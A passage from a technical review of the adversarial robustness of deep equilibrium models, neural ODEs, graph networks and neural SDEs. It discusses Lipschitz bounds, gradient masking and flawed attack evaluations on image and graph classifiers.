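For ordinary networks, bounds built up layer by layer weaken with depth, and a deep equilibrium model behaves like an infinitely deep network. *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter, 2021) avoids this problem by using the monotone condition, and also derives generalisation bounds that do not depend on depth. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) uses polynomial optimisation to compute Lipschitz bounds for any $\ell_q$ norm, and *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* designs models that contract in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Both approaches match the usual limits on pixel changes more closely than a Euclidean bound does.

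Revay and colleagues made the bound a design parameter. They first relax the monotone condition by allowing each state coordinate its own scale, as in the earlier example where different units made a system contracting. The matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

fails Winston and Kolter's condition but meets the relaxed one if the second coordinate has a weight above 4.5. A stricter version of the condition then guarantees that the whole map from input to scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\gamma$, a number that the developer chooses before training.

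The table gives accuracy on MNIST under a single-step attack with Euclidean budgets of 5 and 10. The sensitivity column lists the largest ratio of output change to input change that an attack could find.

| Model | Sensitivity found | Clean | Budget 5 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained equilibrium model | 239 | 97.9% | 51.3% | 22.1% |
| Monotone model | 7.8 | 98.0% | 44.2% | 11.4% |
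| Bound $\gamma = 5$ | 2.9 | 98.2% | 53.6% | 4.6% |
| Bound $\gamma = 1$ | 0.87 | 97.6% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| Bound $\gamma = 0.4$ | 0.37 | 95.6% | 83.9% | 35.0% |
| Bound $\gamma = 0.2$ | 0.18 | 92.6% | 85.6% | 57.4% |

The monotone model has a unique, stable fixed point for every image, yet it does worse under attack than the unconstrained model. A tight bound on sensitivity greatly improves accuracy at an attack budget of 5, but lowering the bound from 1 to 0.2 reduces clean accuracy by 5 points. On SVHN, a convolutional model with a bound of 2 kept 44% accuracy at a budget of 10, compared with 28% for a monotone one, although the bounded model's clean accuracy was 3 points lower.

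A single-step attack is weak evidence for any of these rankings. The unconstrained model has regions of extreme sensitivity that one straight step could easily miss, so its 51.3% may be the least reliable figure in the column. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical MNIST digit has a Euclidean norm of only about 9, and a change of norm 10 could erase it. Unless the experiment rescaled the images, 57.4% cannot be a true robust accuracy. The Lipschitz bounds do not depend on the attack, and they are tight, since at $\gamma = 0.2$ the sensitivity found is 92% of the bound.

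These certificates also apply to ordinary networks. *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) showed that monotone DEQs and several kinds of Lipschitz layer for ordinary networks are special cases of Revay and colleagues' design.

### Attacks on general equilibrium models

Most DEQs have no monotone condition. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) recounts that they failed to resist small perturbations in experiments, although researchers had expected them to because a fixed point can act as a local attractor. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) trained a large DEQ on clean CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy fell from 92.53% to 0% under a 10-step PGD attack at 8/255.

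They then trained DEQs adversarially and found gradient masking. A DEQ usually gets its gradient from the fixed-point equation alone, without going back through the solver's steps. If $J$ is the Jacobian of the layer with respect to the state and $\ell$ is the loss, the backward pass solves

$$a = J^{\top}a + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x^*},$$

which is correct only if the forward solver has actually reached the fixed point.

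The formula can give the wrong derivative when the iteration does not converge. For the layer $f(x,u) = -1.5x + u$, the fixed point is $0.4u$, so the formula gives a derivative of 0.4. Repeatedly applying the layer from $x = 0$ does not converge, and after eight applications the derivative of the state with respect to $u$ is −9.85. The two derivatives have opposite signs, so an attacker who uses the formula moves the input in the wrong direction.

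One of Yang and colleagues' models had this problem. It used eight forward iterations, and its relative error never fell below 0.75, so it was far from a fixed point. Its accuracy rose from 78.24% on clean images to 79.97% under PGD with the fixed-point gradient. PGD with a gradient from unrolled iterations reduced accuracy to 37.07%, and the Square attack, which uses no gradient, reduced it to 5.95%.

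Adversarial training had also used only these ineffective attacks. Yang and colleagues restored convergence by using more iterations (18 forward and 20 backward) or by training with the unrolled gradient, which reduced the relative error to 0.04 in eight iterations.

Convergence removes this error, but a defense that uses the solver's intermediate states can still make a model look more robust than it is. One model appeared to have 75.25% accuracy under attack when it classified from an early state instead of the final one. Accuracy fell to 12.44% when Yang and colleagues estimated gradients at the intermediate states and attacked those states. One estimate updates the backward equation alongside the forward solver, and the other unrolls a few iterations from an intermediate state.

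The most robust version classifies from the average of all the solver's states. The table compares this version with adversarially trained networks of the same size. For each DEQ and each attack, it gives the lowest accuracy under any variant of that attack.

| | Parameters | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Large DEQ | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
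| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Extra-large DEQ | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

Judged by each model's lowest accuracy under attack, both DEQs are behind the networks they are compared with, at 47.12% against 48.51% and 51.70% against 52.19%. They are also less accurate on clean images. Yang and colleagues describe the DEQs as competitive, and the larger one as slightly ahead under AutoAttack. AutoAttack should be stronger than ten steps of PGD, but it is weaker against the DEQs. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, this suggests that the estimated gradients are inaccurate, so better attacks might widen the gap. Without averaging, the final states of the two DEQs reach at most 37.27% and 43.97% accuracy under attack.

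Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in a follow-up, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, that adversarial training does too little to control the intermediate states. They compute the training loss at randomly chosen intermediate states and adjust the input as the iteration proceeds to make the predictions less uncertain. They report that the resulting models are more robust than strong conventional networks. Because the defence changes the input while the model runs, a sound attack has to account for those changes.

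### A Lyapunov condition for equilibrium models

Chu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*, take the step that SODEF took for neural ODEs. Their model, LyaDEQ, treats $F(x) = f(x,u) - x$ as a vector field and learns a convex Lyapunov function $V$. Wherever $F$ does not reduce $V$ fast enough, the model replaces it with the nearest field $\hat F$ that satisfies

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot \hat F(x) \le -\alpha V(x).$$

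An orthogonal layer then spreads the results apart, since stable points of different classes might otherwise lie close together.

The stability guarantee does not apply to the fixed points that distinguish the images. For every input, $V$ is zero at $x = 0$ and positive everywhere else. At an equilibrium the left-hand side of the Lyapunov condition is zero, so with $\alpha > 0$ the only possible equilibrium is $x = 0$. If the modified system ran until it settled, every image would end at the same state, even though the input enters the equation throughout. *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* raises a similar objection to this kind of projection. LyaDEQ can still classify because it passes the output of the modified field to the next layer and does not follow that field to its equilibrium, but this also means the theorem does not cover its predictions.

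The table gives the reported accuracies under PGD. IBP-MonDEQ is a monotone model whose outputs interval arithmetic can bound.

| Data and model | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary DEQ | 97.0% | 46.0% | 45.2% |
| MNIST, LyaDEQ | 96.6% | 50.7% | 50.4% |
| MNIST, IBP-MonDEQ | 99.3% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary DEQ | 87.7% | 33.4% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-10, LyaDEQ | 87.9% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
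| CIFAR-10, IBP-MonDEQ | 80.3% | 27.6% | 23.6% |

On CIFAR-10, LyaDEQ's accuracy falls by 43 points at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and by only one more point at 8/255. Such a plateau is a typical sign of a failing attack, although Chu, Wei and colleagues present it as a strength. The attack had only two steps at the smallest budget and ten at the largest. It also left an undefended ResNet-56 with 36.6% accuracy at 8/255, whereas Yang and colleagues' PGD attack reduced their undefended DEQ to 0%.

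LyaDEQ trained with TRADES has an accuracy at 8/255 of 72.4% under an iterated form of FGSM but only 48.3% under PGD. These attacks differ mainly in PGD's random start, so the gradient at the clean image was probably of little use. On MNIST, even the ordinary DEQ loses half its accuracy when the input changes by two brightness levels, but larger changes cause no further loss, so the test procedure itself may be at fault. These experiments do not establish that the Lyapunov condition improves robustness.

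### Layered networks read as dynamics

A residual layer is an explicit Euler step. Li, He and Lin proposed in 2020 to replace it with an implicit one, in which the correction depends on the layer's output:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_{k+1}).$$

This makes every layer a small equilibrium model with $x_k$ as its input. The argument for monotone DEQs also applies here. If the logarithmic norm of $f$ is at most $\mu < 1$, the layer has exactly one solution for each input and multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most $1/(1-\mu)$.

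Implicit Euler has the advantage of preserving contraction at any step size, but it amplifies differences more than explicit Euler when the dynamics expand. With $f(x) = 0.5x$ and a step size of 1, the explicit layer stretches differences by a factor of 1.5, the exact flow by 1.65 and the implicit layer by 2. Implicit steps therefore protect a network only if training also keeps its dynamics from expanding.

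Huang and colleagues credit the implicit connections with improving stability and robustness, but note that their work is limited to adversarial training. It therefore gives no evidence that a stable discretisation is enough by itself.

Finite-time Lyapunov exponents can also be computed for ordinary feedforward networks, with layers taking the place of time. In an earlier study that Kuehn and Wöhrer summarise, narrow networks behaved like planar neural ODEs, with ridges of high exponents along the decision boundary. Sufficiently wide networks had positive exponents everywhere, and their last layer could separate the classes even when the earlier weights stayed frozen at their random initial values.

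In a network with a random layer, a high exponent does not indicate a nearby class boundary. A layer that maps two coordinates to 1,000 with standard normal weights stretches every difference between inputs about 32-fold, whatever the classes are. The readout then determines which of the stretched directions affect the classification.

This effect cannot occur in planar neural ODEs, because their state has as many coordinates as the input, but it can occur in an image classifier with a wide feature extractor. In such a classifier, a penalty on exponents like the one Kuehn and Wöhrer tested on planar neural ODEs might suppress stretching that is unrelated to the decision.

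Too little stretching is also harmful. Kuehn and Wöhrer cite further work linking good performance to exponents near zero, where differences neither explode nor vanish.

### Graph networks

A graph network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, and each node's state depends on its neighbours. An attacker can change a node's features, or add or remove edges. In a graph neural ODE, changing the edges changes the vector field, so stability with respect to the initial state does not guarantee robustness to such changes.

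Suppose each node's state moves towards those of its neighbours,

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_{j \text{ linked to } i} (x_j - x_i),$$

and its sign at $T = 1$ gives the class. For a fixed graph with symmetric links, this flow never increases the distance between two sets of states. A node that starts at 1 without links stays at 1. If an attacker links it to two nodes that start at −1, it ends at −0.27 and changes class, although nobody has touched its features. The same flow also averages away the differences between linked nodes of different classes, so running it for longer makes matters worse.

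In 2023 Zhao and co-workers argued that Lyapunov stability alone is not enough for robust multi-class classification and proposed graph networks with Hamiltonian dynamics instead. According to *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, the learned energy function of these networks implicitly defines their attractors. That would require damping, because an undamped Hamiltonian flow preserves volume and so cannot have attractors.

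An undamped flow preserves energy. If the energy function is Lipschitz, two states with different energies stay at least a fixed distance apart, which prevents the collapse seen in the averaging example. But resisting an attack requires an upper bound on the distance between trajectories, and energy conservation gives only a lower bound. Nearby trajectories can conserve energy and still drift out of phase, as in the undamped skew-symmetric block.

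The same paper claims tighter output bounds for graph networks of fractional order, in which the rate of change depends on the whole past of the trajectory. Whether the bound is tighter depends on the growth constant and the integration time. With a growth constant of 0.5, the bound for an ordinary equation allows a difference to grow by a factor of 1.65 up to $T = 1$ and 148 up to $T = 10$. For an equation of order one half, the factors are 1.95 and 24. The fractional bound is therefore looser for short integration times and much tighter for long ones. With a growth constant of 1 or more, it is looser at all times.

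### Noise in the dynamics

A neural stochastic differential equation (neural SDE) adds random noise to the motion,

$$dx = f(x,t)\,dt + g(x,t)\,dB,$$

where $B$ is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk, and $g$ sets the strength of the noise. If $g$ does not depend on the state, two trajectories with the same noise differ exactly as they would without it, apart from the change in where $f$ acts on them. Noise that grows with the state can have a stabilising effect. In

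$$dx = 0.5\,x\,dt + 1.5\,x\,dB,$$

where the noise has no preferred direction at any moment, the median factor by which a difference changes up to $T = 1$ is 0.54, while without noise it would be 1.65. In the long run almost every trajectory converges to 0.

This is a weaker kind of stability than contraction. The average factor is 1.65, and differences grow in about a third of the runs up to $T = 1$. This stability therefore gives no guarantee for a single run of a classifier that reads its state at a finite time.

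Noise also makes robustness harder to measure. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 added only to the initial state, the bistable equation gives the right class in 69% of runs from a start at 0.05. After an attacker shifts the start to −0.01, it still does so in 46% of runs. A test with one run per image would therefore give 46% accuracy under this attack, while a majority vote over many runs would be wrong. The vote changes at 0, the same boundary as without noise. Evaluators should therefore attack and score the averaged prediction, as with random solver tolerances.

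Huang and colleagues describe a closely related design that uses ensembles of ResNets with noisy activations, motivated by the link between random motion and diffusion equations. These ensembles improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. As with the implicit connections, the improvement was in addition to that from adversarial training.
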